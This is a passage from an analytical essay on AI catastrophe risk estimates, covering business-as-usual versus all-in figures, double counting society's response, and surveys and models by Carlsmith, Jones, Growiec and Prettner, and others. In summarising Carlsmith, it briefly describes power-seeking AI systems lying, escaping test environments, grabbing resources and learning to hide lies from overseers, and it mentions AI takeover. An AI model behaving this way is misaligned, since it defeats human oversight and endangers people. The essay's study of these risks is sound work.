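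The most serious limitation for catastrophe estimates is that all these methods need correct labels. The running example's numbers are consistent, so the method would leave them unchanged. But if the analyst mistakenly labels the business-as-usual 30% as a second all-in estimate, it will appear to conflict with the 15%. Given just those two answers, the method produces 22.5%, the same as the naive average.

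Jones also considers the case where the analyst doesn't know what each expert's answer is conditional on. Jones's solution requires a model of how the world changes over time, and it assumes that the experts' private observations are independent once the true state is known. In simulations it came fairly close to the best possible method, but its estimates were overconfident. There is no such model for AI catastrophe, so asking people what they assumed is much better.

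### Reporting the sensitivity

Suppose three people have published estimates, and the analyst wants an all-in number. The discount is probably about 0.5 but could plausibly be anything from 0.3 to 0.7.

| Published estimate | Label | All-in value with a discount of 0.5 | All-in value with a discount of 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Business-as-usual | 20% | 12% to 28% |
| 10% | All-in | 10% | 10% |
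| 30% | None | 15% or 30% | 9% to 30% |
| Mean, 26.7% | | 15% to 20% | 10% to 23% |

The mean of the published numbers, 26.7%, lies outside even the widest range. The missing label accounts for all of the uncertainty in the third column and much of it in the last, so writing to the person who said 30% is a good use of the analyst's time.

The precision needed depends on the decision. If a fund would act on any risk above 5%, every value in the table leads to the same action, but if its threshold is 20%, the choice of label and discount could determine whether it acts. Similarly, given reports of 30% and 80%, the pooling rules that Tammet and colleagues compare return values from 55% to 86%, yet four of them lead to the same decision when the threshold is 50%.

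### Whether to produce a number at all

Some critics, including the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, would not convert these estimates at all. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster could justify such a number with past cases, but nothing similar enough to AI extinction has happened. A reliable theory could also justify it, as it does for asteroids, where scientists use thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones strike. AI has no equivalent theory. That leaves personal judgment, which they consider a guess that the forecaster doesn't have to explain.

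A good track record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate small risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1%. That forecaster could exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Telling the two apart by their scores would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think pooling forecasts helps, because forecasters may share biases. For example, people who worry about AI may be more likely to study it or take up forecasting.

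These objections apply to conversion too. An estimate of a is a guess, and multiplying it by guesses for r and e won't make it more reliable. Converting a panel's answers also doesn't correct for any bias from who chose to join it.

But the objections are weaker against r than against a. Forecasters do have a record on questions like whether a parliament will pass a particular law by a particular date. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, and they want forecasters to explain how they reached their numbers. Splitting an all-in estimate into its parts goes some way towards that, because it separates a political forecast that people can check from a judgment about the technology that they mostly can't.

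They recommend policies that would work across a range of risk estimates and still do some good if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A commenter objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that policies should also work if the risk is high. The commenter has a point, because claiming that restrictions increase the risk means claiming that b is greater than a, which needs evidence like any other claim.

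Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, objects mainly to using a single number. He imagines a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three sides that nobody has seen. The evidence guarantees a star on only one of the six sides, so what he calls Belief is 1/6. Four sides could have a star, so Plausibility is 4/6. Someone asked for a probability might say 1/3, based on the visible sides. For AI, Lohn would still ask people for a probability, but he would also ask how certain they are that the catastrophe will occur and how certain they are that it won't. He treats the remainder, which is assigned to neither outcome, as ignorance.

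Lohn's approach can reveal differences that are lost in a single probability, but combining the experts' answers is harder. He gives the example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If both assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If both assign the rest to confidence that no catastrophe will occur, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that having several methods with such varied and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming.

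Lohn's extra questions also leave the response unspecified, and someone could be certain of catastrophe if nobody acts but quite uncertain of it overall. But his framework suits an analyst who accepts the running example's 30% and 5% and has no idea whether the package will happen. Her Belief in catastrophe is 5%, because that much risk remains even with the package. Its Plausibility is 30%. She is 70% certain that there will be no catastrophe, and the remaining 25% is ignorance about the response. Lohn's formula for turning such answers into one probability leaves out that 25% and divides 5% by the other 75%, which gives 6.7%. That would be correct only if the package had a 93% chance of happening, which she doesn't believe, so the range of 5% to 30% represents her view more accurately.

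A pension fund may still have to settle on one figure, and it can use the all-in estimate as long as it also knows the range. For most other purposes a range is better, provided its width is explained. The 5% to 30% range here reflects uncertainty about what society will do, so the legislator can narrow it by passing the package. Legislation wouldn't narrow the 15% to 30% range for an unlabelled estimate, because that range reflects uncertainty about what the person who gave the estimate meant.

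## Counting the response twice

A response discount is meant for an estimate that leaves out the response. Applying it to an all-in estimate counts the response twice. In the running example, the analyst's 15% already allows for a 60% chance of the package of laws and safety work. Suppose a modeller finds that 15% on a list, reasons that society will surely do something about the danger, and multiplies by the example's discount of 0.5. The result is 7.5%, half of what the analyst believes.

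The all-in estimate is a(1 − re), and the second discount turns it into a(1 − re)². The analyst would estimate 7.5% only if she thought the package was 90% likely, since 10% × 30% + 90% × 5% = 7.5%.

Applying the discount twice can also give an estimate that is too low for any probability of the response. Suppose the package would cut the 30% only to 15%, and is 80% likely. The all-in estimate is then 18%, so the discount factor is 0.6. Applying that factor again gives 10.8%, which is less than the 15% that would remain if the package were certain.

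Double counting makes an estimate too low by a factor of 1/(1 − re). That factor is 2 in the running example, but 10 for someone who expects the response to remove 90% of the risk. The error is therefore largest for people who expect the response to remove the most risk, and their estimates tend to be low already.

### Discounting a mixed panel

On the panel where half the members answered 30% and half answered 15%, the mean was 22.5%. A modeller who notices that some members left out the societal response might multiply the mean by 0.5, which gives 11.25%. This is too low, because every member's estimate is 15% when the response is included. Halving the mean correctly reduces the 30% answers to 15%, but it also reduces the 15% answers, which already included the response, to 7.5%.

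Leaving the mean undiscounted is also wrong, and which mistake is worse depends on how much of the panel left out the response. If only a fifth had, the mean would be 18%, which is fairly close to 15%, while the discounted figure of 9% would be much too low.

The multiplier that corrects the mean is (1 − re)/[w + (1 − w)(1 − re)], where w is again the share of the panel that left out the response. If half the panel left it out, the multiplier is 0.5/0.75, or 2/3, which lowers the mean from 22.5% to 15%. Using the formula requires knowing w, but anyone who knows which members left out the response can convert their answers one by one instead.

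### When a policy changes the odds

Double counting is harder to spot when something really has changed. In the earlier case, a treaty negotiation raises the chance of the package from 60% to 80%, which lowers the risk from 15% to 10%.

A modeller who has only the published 15% might work out the discount for an 80% chance of a response, which is 1 − 0.8 × 5/6 = 1/3, and multiply the 15% by it. That gives 5%, which is the risk if the package were certain, although the treaty is still under negotiation. The calculation wrongly credits the treaty with the whole 80% chance, when the 15% already included a 60% chance. This makes the treaty appear to remove ten percentage points of risk when it really removes five.

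The right multiplier comes from writing the all-in estimate before and after the change. Before, it is p = a(1 − re). Afterwards it is p′ = a(1 − r′e′), where r′ and e′ are the new response probability and effectiveness. Dividing the second by the first gives

p′ = p × (1 − r′e′)/(1 − re)

For the treaty, the multiplier is (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3, which brings 15% down to 10%.

The business-as-usual estimate, a, cancels out, so a modeller can update an all-in estimate without knowing it. If expectations about the response haven't changed, the multiplier is 1 and the estimate stays the same. If the talks collapse and the chance of the package falls to 40%, the multiplier is 4/3 and the risk rises to 20%. A modeller who always applies an ordinary discount would lower the estimate even after a setback like this.

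Calculating the multiplier still requires knowing how much the expert expected the response to reduce the risk, and small errors in that figure matter more when it is high. Suppose the modeller now thinks the response will remove 95% of the risk on average. The expert's estimate should fall by half if the expert had assumed 90%, and by three quarters if the expert had assumed 80%.

Like the discount, the multiplier assumes that the response is independent of the danger. In the earlier example of an alert society, people responded in 90% of the dangerous futures and 30% of the harmless ones, and the all-in risk was 7.5%. If a treaty raised the response rate to 70% in the harmless futures but left it at 90% in the dangerous ones, the overall chance of a response would rise from 60% to 80%. The risk would still be 7.5%, because all the additional responses would occur in harmless futures.

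A legislator can make a related mistake by treating 15% as the risk without the package. If the package removes five sixths of that, 2.5% remains, and the package seems to be worth 12.5 percentage points. But the risk without the package is 30%, so it is worth 25 points. Double counting here makes AI look safer than it is and the law look less useful.

### Partial overlap

The modeller often has a wider response in mind than the expert did. Suppose the modeller expects governments to add inspections of data centres to the package. The package still has a 60% chance of being adopted, but it would now remove 90% of the risk instead of five sixths. The multiplier is (1 − 0.6 × 0.9)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.92, and the estimate falls from 15% to 13.8%. Multiplying by 0.46, the full discount for the wider package, would count the original package twice and give 6.9%.

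The inspections reduce the risk only slightly in this example because they come only with the package, and 12 of the 15 percentage points of risk come from futures without it.

A second discount on an all-in estimate is legitimate if it covers a response the expert did not consider. Suppose there is a 50% chance that companies agree on an emergency shutdown plan, whether or not the package passes, and that the plan would remove 40% of the remaining risk. If the expert's estimate left out this plan, the multiplier is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.8, and the estimate falls to 12%.

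Shah's 10% estimate, for example, already accounts for careful AI companies and for researchers who fix problems as they appear, but not for extra work by longtermists. Aird could reasonably halve it to allow for that extra work, but discounting it for the companies or the researchers would count their response twice.

### Using a business-as-usual estimate as a forecast

The opposite error is to treat a business-as-usual estimate as a forecast and apply no discount. A pension fund that reads the analyst's 30% this way will prepare for twice the risk she expects. Many people make the same mistake with RCP8.5.

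The overestimate carries through later steps. If the fund hears about the treaty and correctly applies the multiplier of 2/3, it gets 20% instead of 10%. A fund that spends too much on one risk has less left for the others, so the higher number is not necessarily the cautious choice. The forecast may also look like a false alarm if the package passes and no catastrophe follows, even though the analyst had expected the package to remove most of the danger.

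### Carlsmith's six premises

Published estimates rarely include enough detail to show where they account for society's response. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, is an exception. He considers AI systems that can make plans, understand how power works in the real world, and outperform the best people at tasks such as science, hacking or military strategy. His concern is that such systems will seek power in ways nobody intended. He estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 using six premises, giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

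| Premise | Probability | Running product | Response already included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | None |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | None |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | Regulation, liability and public backlash make doubtful systems less attractive |
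| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | People react to earlier, smaller failures |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | People correct the problem after the damage |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | None |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

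Carlsmith's total already includes society's response, but none of the premises is called "society responds", so a reader who sees only the total could easily miss it. He expects a good number of "warning shots", meaning cases where people catch weaker systems lying, breaking out of test environments or grabbing resources. The fourth premise can be true only if people fail to respond to these well enough, and the possibility that they will respond well enough is one of his main reasons for giving the premise a 35% chance of being false. The fifth premise is false if people contain the damage, and he thinks it possible that "the world gets its act together at that point".

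He says that after a serious incident, companies might recall products, governments might pass laws or sign agreements, and a frightening enough failure could lead to worldwide bans that would otherwise be out of the question. He mentions precedents such as the restraint on human cloning and the retreat from nuclear power after high-profile accidents. He thinks such corrections could well be enough to avert catastrophe.

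Suppose a modeller halves the 5% because society would fix the problem. Carlsmith's chain would give the same result, 2.6%, if the probability of the fifth premise fell from 40% to 20%. The modeller has in effect raised the chance that humanity recovers control after a trillion-dollar disaster from 60% to 80%. There may be good arguments for that change, but "society would respond" isn't one of them, because Carlsmith had already considered society's response.

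Carlsmith had also considered reasons why the response might fail. People can notice a problem without solving it. If they penalise a system for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems are better at predicting what people will catch, so the warnings may become rarer while the danger grows. Some companies or governments may go ahead regardless, for profit or power. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, but more than 30 years later the problem was still unsolved and getting worse. A modeller who adds an optimistic factor at the end ignores these objections.

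Carlsmith doesn't give a business-as-usual estimate, but his numbers limit what it could be. If all his doubt about the fourth and fifth premises came from the expected response, removing the response would raise both to 100% and the total to about 20%. If all his doubt about the third premise also came from the response, the total would be 49%. His business-as-usual estimate must be well below that, since much of his doubt is about the technology. He thinks that training systems not to seek power may turn out not to be very hard, and that the systems' abilities may be too limited for large-scale damage. To estimate his total without a response, a modeller should re-estimate each premise. If the fourth were 80% without a response and the fifth 60%, the total would be 9.5%. Those two values are invented, but readers can argue about each of them, which they can't do with a single factor for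 everything society might do.

Carlsmith's 2022 revision, to above 10%, probably reflects a change in the response he expected as well as in the technology. Even if he had been certain of the first, second and sixth premises, the product would have risen only to 10.4%, so he had probably become more worried about at least one of the other three, which include the response. He gave no new numbers for the premises, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from each.

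Shorter versions of the argument make the societal response even harder to see. In an appendix, Carlsmith reduces the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The 20% is the chance that unsafe systems in use will disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. It covers everything from the first warnings to the final loss of control, and a reader who hadn't seen the longer version would have little reason to suspect that the 20% allows for recalls, treaties and bans.

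Some objections to Carlsmith's argument don't concern society's response. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the reasoning behind the third and fourth premises. He accepts that power would help an AI system achieve many different goals, but he denies that this makes the system likely to seek power regardless of the consequences. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires systems whose goals are so badly wrong that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to achieve them. Thorstad finds no good evidence that training will produce such systems.

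Someone persuaded by Thorstad should lower the probabilities of the third and fourth premises. This treats the technology itself as less dangerous, so it doesn't count the response twice. But multiplying the final 5% by a "Thorstad factor" could count some of his argument twice, because Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise already includes a fair chance that safe systems are not so hard to build. As before, it is safer to revise the probability of the premise itself.

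Thorstad also restates the premises without making each conditional on the earlier ones. This doesn't affect whether each premise is true, but anyone who assigned probabilities to his versions and multiplied them would count earlier premises twice. On Carlsmith's numbers, the overall chance that humanity loses power in this way is 5.4%, which already includes the probabilities of the first four premises. Multiplying by those four probabilities again would give 0.7%.

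### A model that starts from today's risk

Models that take a catastrophe estimate from another source usually use it in a further calculation, such as subtracting the effect of safety research or working out how much to spend. They count a response twice if the estimate already includes the response's effect and the later calculation subtracts that effect again.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, asks whether delaying superintelligent AI would make humanity safer. A delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but it also prolongs exposure to other dangers that a friendly superintelligence might prevent. He starts with Ord's 10% estimate of existential risk from AI and notes that it already allows for major efforts to reduce the risk, and would probably be far higher without any.

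He then avoids double counting in the part of the model that measures the benefit of delay. Instead of using Ord's 10%, he estimates how likely a catastrophe would be if superintelligence arrived immediately, in 2022. He guesses 50%, because some safety research had already happened but not much, and subtracts about one percentage point for each further year of research. Because the 50% excludes future research, the subtraction counts that research only once. If he had subtracted a point a year from Ord's 10%, the risk would have disappeared within a decade, largely through research that Ord had already taken into account.

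Ord's 10% is based on a 20% chance of losing control if advanced AI arrives this century. In McAleese's model, the risk falls from 50% and reaches 20% in 2052. Several of the forecasts he cites give even odds of advanced AI by around 2040, when the risk in his model is still 32%. McAleese is therefore more pessimistic than Ord unless advanced AI arrives late or other responses, such as regulation, make up the difference.

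For the other risks, McAleese keeps Ord's all-in figures. He combines engineered pandemics and two categories of less familiar dangers into about 8% for the century, and compares this with Ord's 10% for AI. The comparison is consistent because both figures include a response. They are less suitable for measuring how much risk a delay would add. Ord may have expected friendly AI to help prevent pandemics in some futures. If so, the risk during a long wait for AI would be higher than his average. Using that average would then be a mismatch of baselines, but McAleese doesn't discount the same response twice anywhere in the calculation.

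### A model that imports a list

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, takes its estimates from a p(doom) list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. Growiec and Prettner reproduce each figure from four probabilities. The first, p₁, is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives. The second, p₂, is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions. After a takeover, p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, and p₄ is the chance that initially good goals go wrong later and the AI resists correction. The total is

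p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner chose the four values to match each published total, and they warn readers not to attribute those values to the people on the list.

Each part of the formula can already include a societal response. A decision never to build such AI would lower p₁, and keeping people in charge would lower p₂. Growiec and Prettner write that the chance of getting the goals right will depend greatly on today's investment in safety research. A further discount for a moratorium or for safety research could therefore count the same response twice, but they don't apply one. They calculate how much of its consumption humanity should give up each year to remove the risk completely, so the text shows no double counting.

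It does show something closer to the opposite error. The spending calculation starts when AI takes over, which amounts to setting p₁ and p₂ to 100%. To match Elon Musk's estimate of 10–20%, Growiec and Prettner use values of 100%, 80%, 10% and 10%, for a total of 15%. To match the superforecasters' 0.38%, they use 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The totals differ by a factor of 40, but the last two values are the same. Once a takeover is certain, both sets of values give a 19% risk, and the paper links the same willingness to pay to both. The calculation therefore leaves out the superforecasters' doubts about whether AI will ever take over, including any regulation they were counting on to prevent it.

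The same thing happens with Yann LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01%. Growiec and Prettner match it with a 50% chance that the technology arrives, a 1% chance of a takeover and 1% for each of the other two values. They label this row "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI", which is a kind of response. They conclude that even on this estimate, humanity should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year. But that calculation uses a risk of about 2%, because it assumes a takeover happens, and the values they matched to LeCun's estimate put the chance of that at 1 in 200.

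With a 3% discount rate and 30% annual growth, humanity in their model would give up 25% of consumption a year to remove the 2% risk. Putting back the 1-in-200 chance of a takeover reduces this to about 0.14%. Their broader conclusion that the world spends too little on AI safety still holds after this correction, if money can remove the risk. On their figures for American consumption, 0.14% is about $27 billion a year for the United States alone, and they cite an estimate that the whole world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020.

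### A model that defines its starting point

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, builds the response into his model openly. He writes the risk of extinction as

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything on reducing it, φ is the share of the risk that money could remove, and x is how much each of N people spends. The constant α measures how well the spending works. Because of the exponential term, each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before.

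In his main case, δ₀ is 1%, half of that is removable, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He values an American life at $10 million, in line with government practice, and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. In the terms of the running example, 1% is the business-as-usual estimate, 0.67% is the with-response estimate, and the effectiveness is one third. The baseline is unusually strict, since "zero mitigation" excludes even the safety work already happening.

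The model counts the societal response twice only if the 1% already includes it. Jones mentions the survey by Grace and colleagues, with its medians of 5% and 10%, as a reason to take the risk seriously, but he doesn't derive his 1% from it. He adopts 1% as a deliberately cautious benchmark and also tries values between 0% and 2%, and in one variation up to 10%. The text therefore doesn't show double counting. Replacing his 1% with a survey median might well introduce it, because respondents weren't told to leave out the societal response.

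Suppose 1% were an all-in estimate from people who expected the response to halve the risk. The correct δ₀ would then be 2%. For that value, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 23.2% of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 1.2%. Using 1% instead would understate both the best level of spending and the remaining risk.

When the risk is smaller, the error can reverse the recommendation. Jones's formula justifies spending nearly 6% of GDP a year if δ₀ is 0.4%, but nothing if it is 0.2%. A government could decide not to fund a response because the risk estimate it used already assumed that someone would fund one.

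### A test for imported estimates

A modeller can check for double counting before using anyone else's estimate.

1. Find the original question or statement and write down what it assumes about the response. A list or a news summary won't do, because the condition often gets lost on the way.
2. Describe the response in the new model just as specifically, with its starting date. "Safety research after 2022" can be compared with what an expert assumed, but "society adapts" can't.
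3. Ask whether the expert would raise the estimate on learning that this response was impossible. Carlsmith would, if he learned that nobody would react to warning shots, so his estimate already includes that reaction. McAleese's 50% for superintelligence in 2022 wouldn't change if all later research were impossible, so he can subtract the effect of that research.
4. If the expert would not raise the estimate, apply the full discount. If the expert would, multiply by (1 − r′e′)/(1 − re), which leaves the estimate unchanged unless the modeller expects more or less from the response than the expert did. If there is no way to tell, run the model both ways and report both results.
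5. Compare the result with the risk that would remain if the response were certain. A lower number means that something has gone wrong. An equal number, like the 5% from the treaty example, is wrong too unless the response really is certain. A higher number could still be wrong, since the twice-discounted 7.5% would pass this check.

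## Studies that measure risk with and without a response

Converting an estimate, or checking it for double counting, requires knowing how likely society is to respond and how effective the response would be. Most of the values used so far for these were invented. A few studies together supply some of the missing values by asking people how large AI risk would be under different assumptions about what society does.

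### The 2026 Delphi study

The largest of these studies, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination and fraud to weapons and systems that pursue goals of their own. The experts answered anonymously in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. They could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

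For each risk, the experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years from 2025 to 2030. They did this under two scenarios. In "Business as Usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but "do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". In "Pragmatic Mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The same experts therefore gave both a business-as-usual estimate and a with-response estimate for the same event and period.

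The event is much milder than an existential catastrophe. An outcome counts as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level. With mitigations, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The table gives both estimates for five of the risks, with the mitigation effectiveness that each pair implies.

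| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Implied effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or the system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states releasing unsafe systems because they are racing each other. The mitigations reduce both risks by about ten percentage points, which is a larger share of the risk from competitive dynamics because that risk starts lower.

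For the four risks that fell most, the implied effectiveness is between 43% and 58%. These experts expected considerably less from pragmatic measures than the invented analyst in the running example, who expects her package to remove 83% of the risk. The six risks that started below 10% can't have fallen by more than half, since none ended below 5%.

These percentages describe the panel better than they describe any one member. Calculating effectiveness from average estimates gives more weight to experts who think the risk is large. If one expert lowers an estimate from 40% to 20% and another goes from 2% to 0.2%, their individual estimates imply that the response is 50% and 90% effective, respectively. The averages fall from 21% to 10.1%, which implies 52%.

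A bigger problem is that Saeri and colleagues did not tell the experts what the mitigations were. They kept the description short because they thought a more specific one, such as a share of GDP, might anchor people on a number whose practical meaning even specialists wouldn't know. They warn that experts may have imagined different policies, which makes the comparison between the scenarios noisier. One expert who answered 12% could have assumed compulsory testing, while another who gave the same answer could have assumed little more than better security at AI companies. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask which mitigations would work or how feasible they are, so the 44% is derived from two risk estimates rather than judged directly by the experts.

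In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, with and without specific policies. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives a median of 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. With the same AI capability, the median fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

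The two safeguards therefore remove 68% of the total risk, or 89% of the risk that AI had added. A modeller who uses either figure has to apply it to the matching baseline.

### Why the Delphi study gives no all-in estimate

The all-in estimate for dangerous capabilities must lie between 12% and 21.5% if the mitigations don't increase the risk. It would be 19.1% if the mitigations had a 25% chance of being implemented and 14.4% if they had a 75% chance. Nobody asked the experts for that chance, so the study provides a and b but not r.

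Asking forecasters for r now wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because two people could look back from 2030 and disagree about whether "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" had been made. Forecasters would need a list of measures before they could forecast whether governments and companies will adopt them.

Adding up the 24 risks would not give a total risk for AI either. The categories overlap, so one disaster could be counted several times. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would happen.

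The participants may also have been more worried than other experts, since many volunteered for a survey on AI risk and each rated the risks closest to their own work. This probably affects both estimates more than the ratio between them. The ratio has a different weakness, because anyone who estimates risk with and without mitigations side by side can guess which number should be lower.

### The expert panel's ninth wave

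The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that varied the speed of AI progress instead of the societal response. The survey was the ninth wave of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. An event counted as a catastrophe in this survey if it killed over a tenth of humanity within five years.

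The experts' medians depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The unconditional medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's later announcement, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Unconditional | Rapid progress |
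|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The panel's 0.3% by 2030 is far below the 21.5% that the Delphi experts gave for dangerous capabilities alone over almost the same period. Most of the gap probably comes from how severe an event must be to count. The panel also forecast a smaller "major harm event", in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put this at 62% by 2050 and gave a one-in-four chance that, if it happens at all, it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16%, which is close to the Delphi figures. The Delphi study's definition of a catastrophe also includes a loss of $100 billion, so it covers some events that the panel counts only as major harm.

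The unconditional 2% is closest to an all-in estimate. The question set no condition, and forecasters expected at least some adaptation, judging by their explanations. They agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

The 1% and 5% are not estimates with and without a response, because society could respond or fail to respond in either scenario. A response, such as a moratorium agreed by governments, might also be the reason progress is slow. Part of the fivefold difference would then be an effect of the response, but the survey doesn't show how much.

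### Why a 50% chance of a restriction is not r

The same panel gave an estimate that looks like the missing response probability. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

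A modeller might take the panel's 2% for 2050, set r to 50%, take an effectiveness of 44% from the Delphi study, and multiply the 2% by the resulting discount factor of 0.78 to get 1.6%. The most obvious mistake is double counting, because the forecasters who gave the 2% could already allow for any restriction they expected.

The 50% would be the wrong number even with a true business-as-usual estimate. The forecast requires only a single restriction by any one of three authorities, so a government that delayed one model by a few weeks would seem to satisfy it, but nobody would expect that delay to remove 44% of the risk. The panel estimated the probability of a restriction, but it did not estimate the risk with and without one, so the effect of a restriction on the risk is unknown.

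Some government responses also fall outside the definition. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute didn't count this as a restriction on initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models.

The chance of a restriction also depends on how dangerous AI is. Forecasters who expected a restriction early cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. On their view, a restriction would be most likely in the futures where AI is most dangerous. Forecasters who expected one late thought that companies' own restraint would substitute for government action, or that governments would regulate how people use AI rather than whether a company may publish it. On their view, the absence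 of a restriction might only mean that companies had responded instead.

### Forecasts by AI models, and a policy workshop

In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophic risks. It uses the median forecast of four models: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. On 10 September the median chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

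The dashboard also has conditional forecasts, but these are again conditional on capability. Each model assumed that the best AI system's score on a capability index six months later would be at the 75th percentile of the model's own forecast. Under this assumption, the forecast risk by 2030 was 1.42 times as high. The accompanying white paper adds preliminary forecasts conditional on policy scenarios, but the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives no figures for them.

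This approach could help most with policy scenarios. Saeri and colleagues kept their 24 categories broad partly because finer ones would have exhausted the participants, but AI models can generate values of a, b and r for hundreds of precisely worded policies. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark, though good scores on questions that resolve quickly are weaker evidence of accuracy about a catastrophe by 2050. The models may also have learned from the same published estimates, including their unlabelled assumptions, in which case agreement between models would add little evidence.

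Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop in 2023 that also examined policies. Professional forecasters and subject experts combined scenarios for AI's future with probability forecasts to begin identifying the policies that would most reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI. The Future of Life Institute published that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

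An all-in estimate requires knowing both which policy is most effective and how likely anyone is to adopt it. The package in the running example would remove five sixths of the risk, but if it had only a 5% chance of happening, the all-in estimate would be 28.75%, barely below the business-as-usual 30%.

### How much disagreement the response can explain

People who disagree about AI risk often disagree about society too. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 project that makes it possible to test how much this matters. Eleven people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, debated for eight weeks in an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. By the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and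 the sceptics' was 0.12%.

The definition required either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

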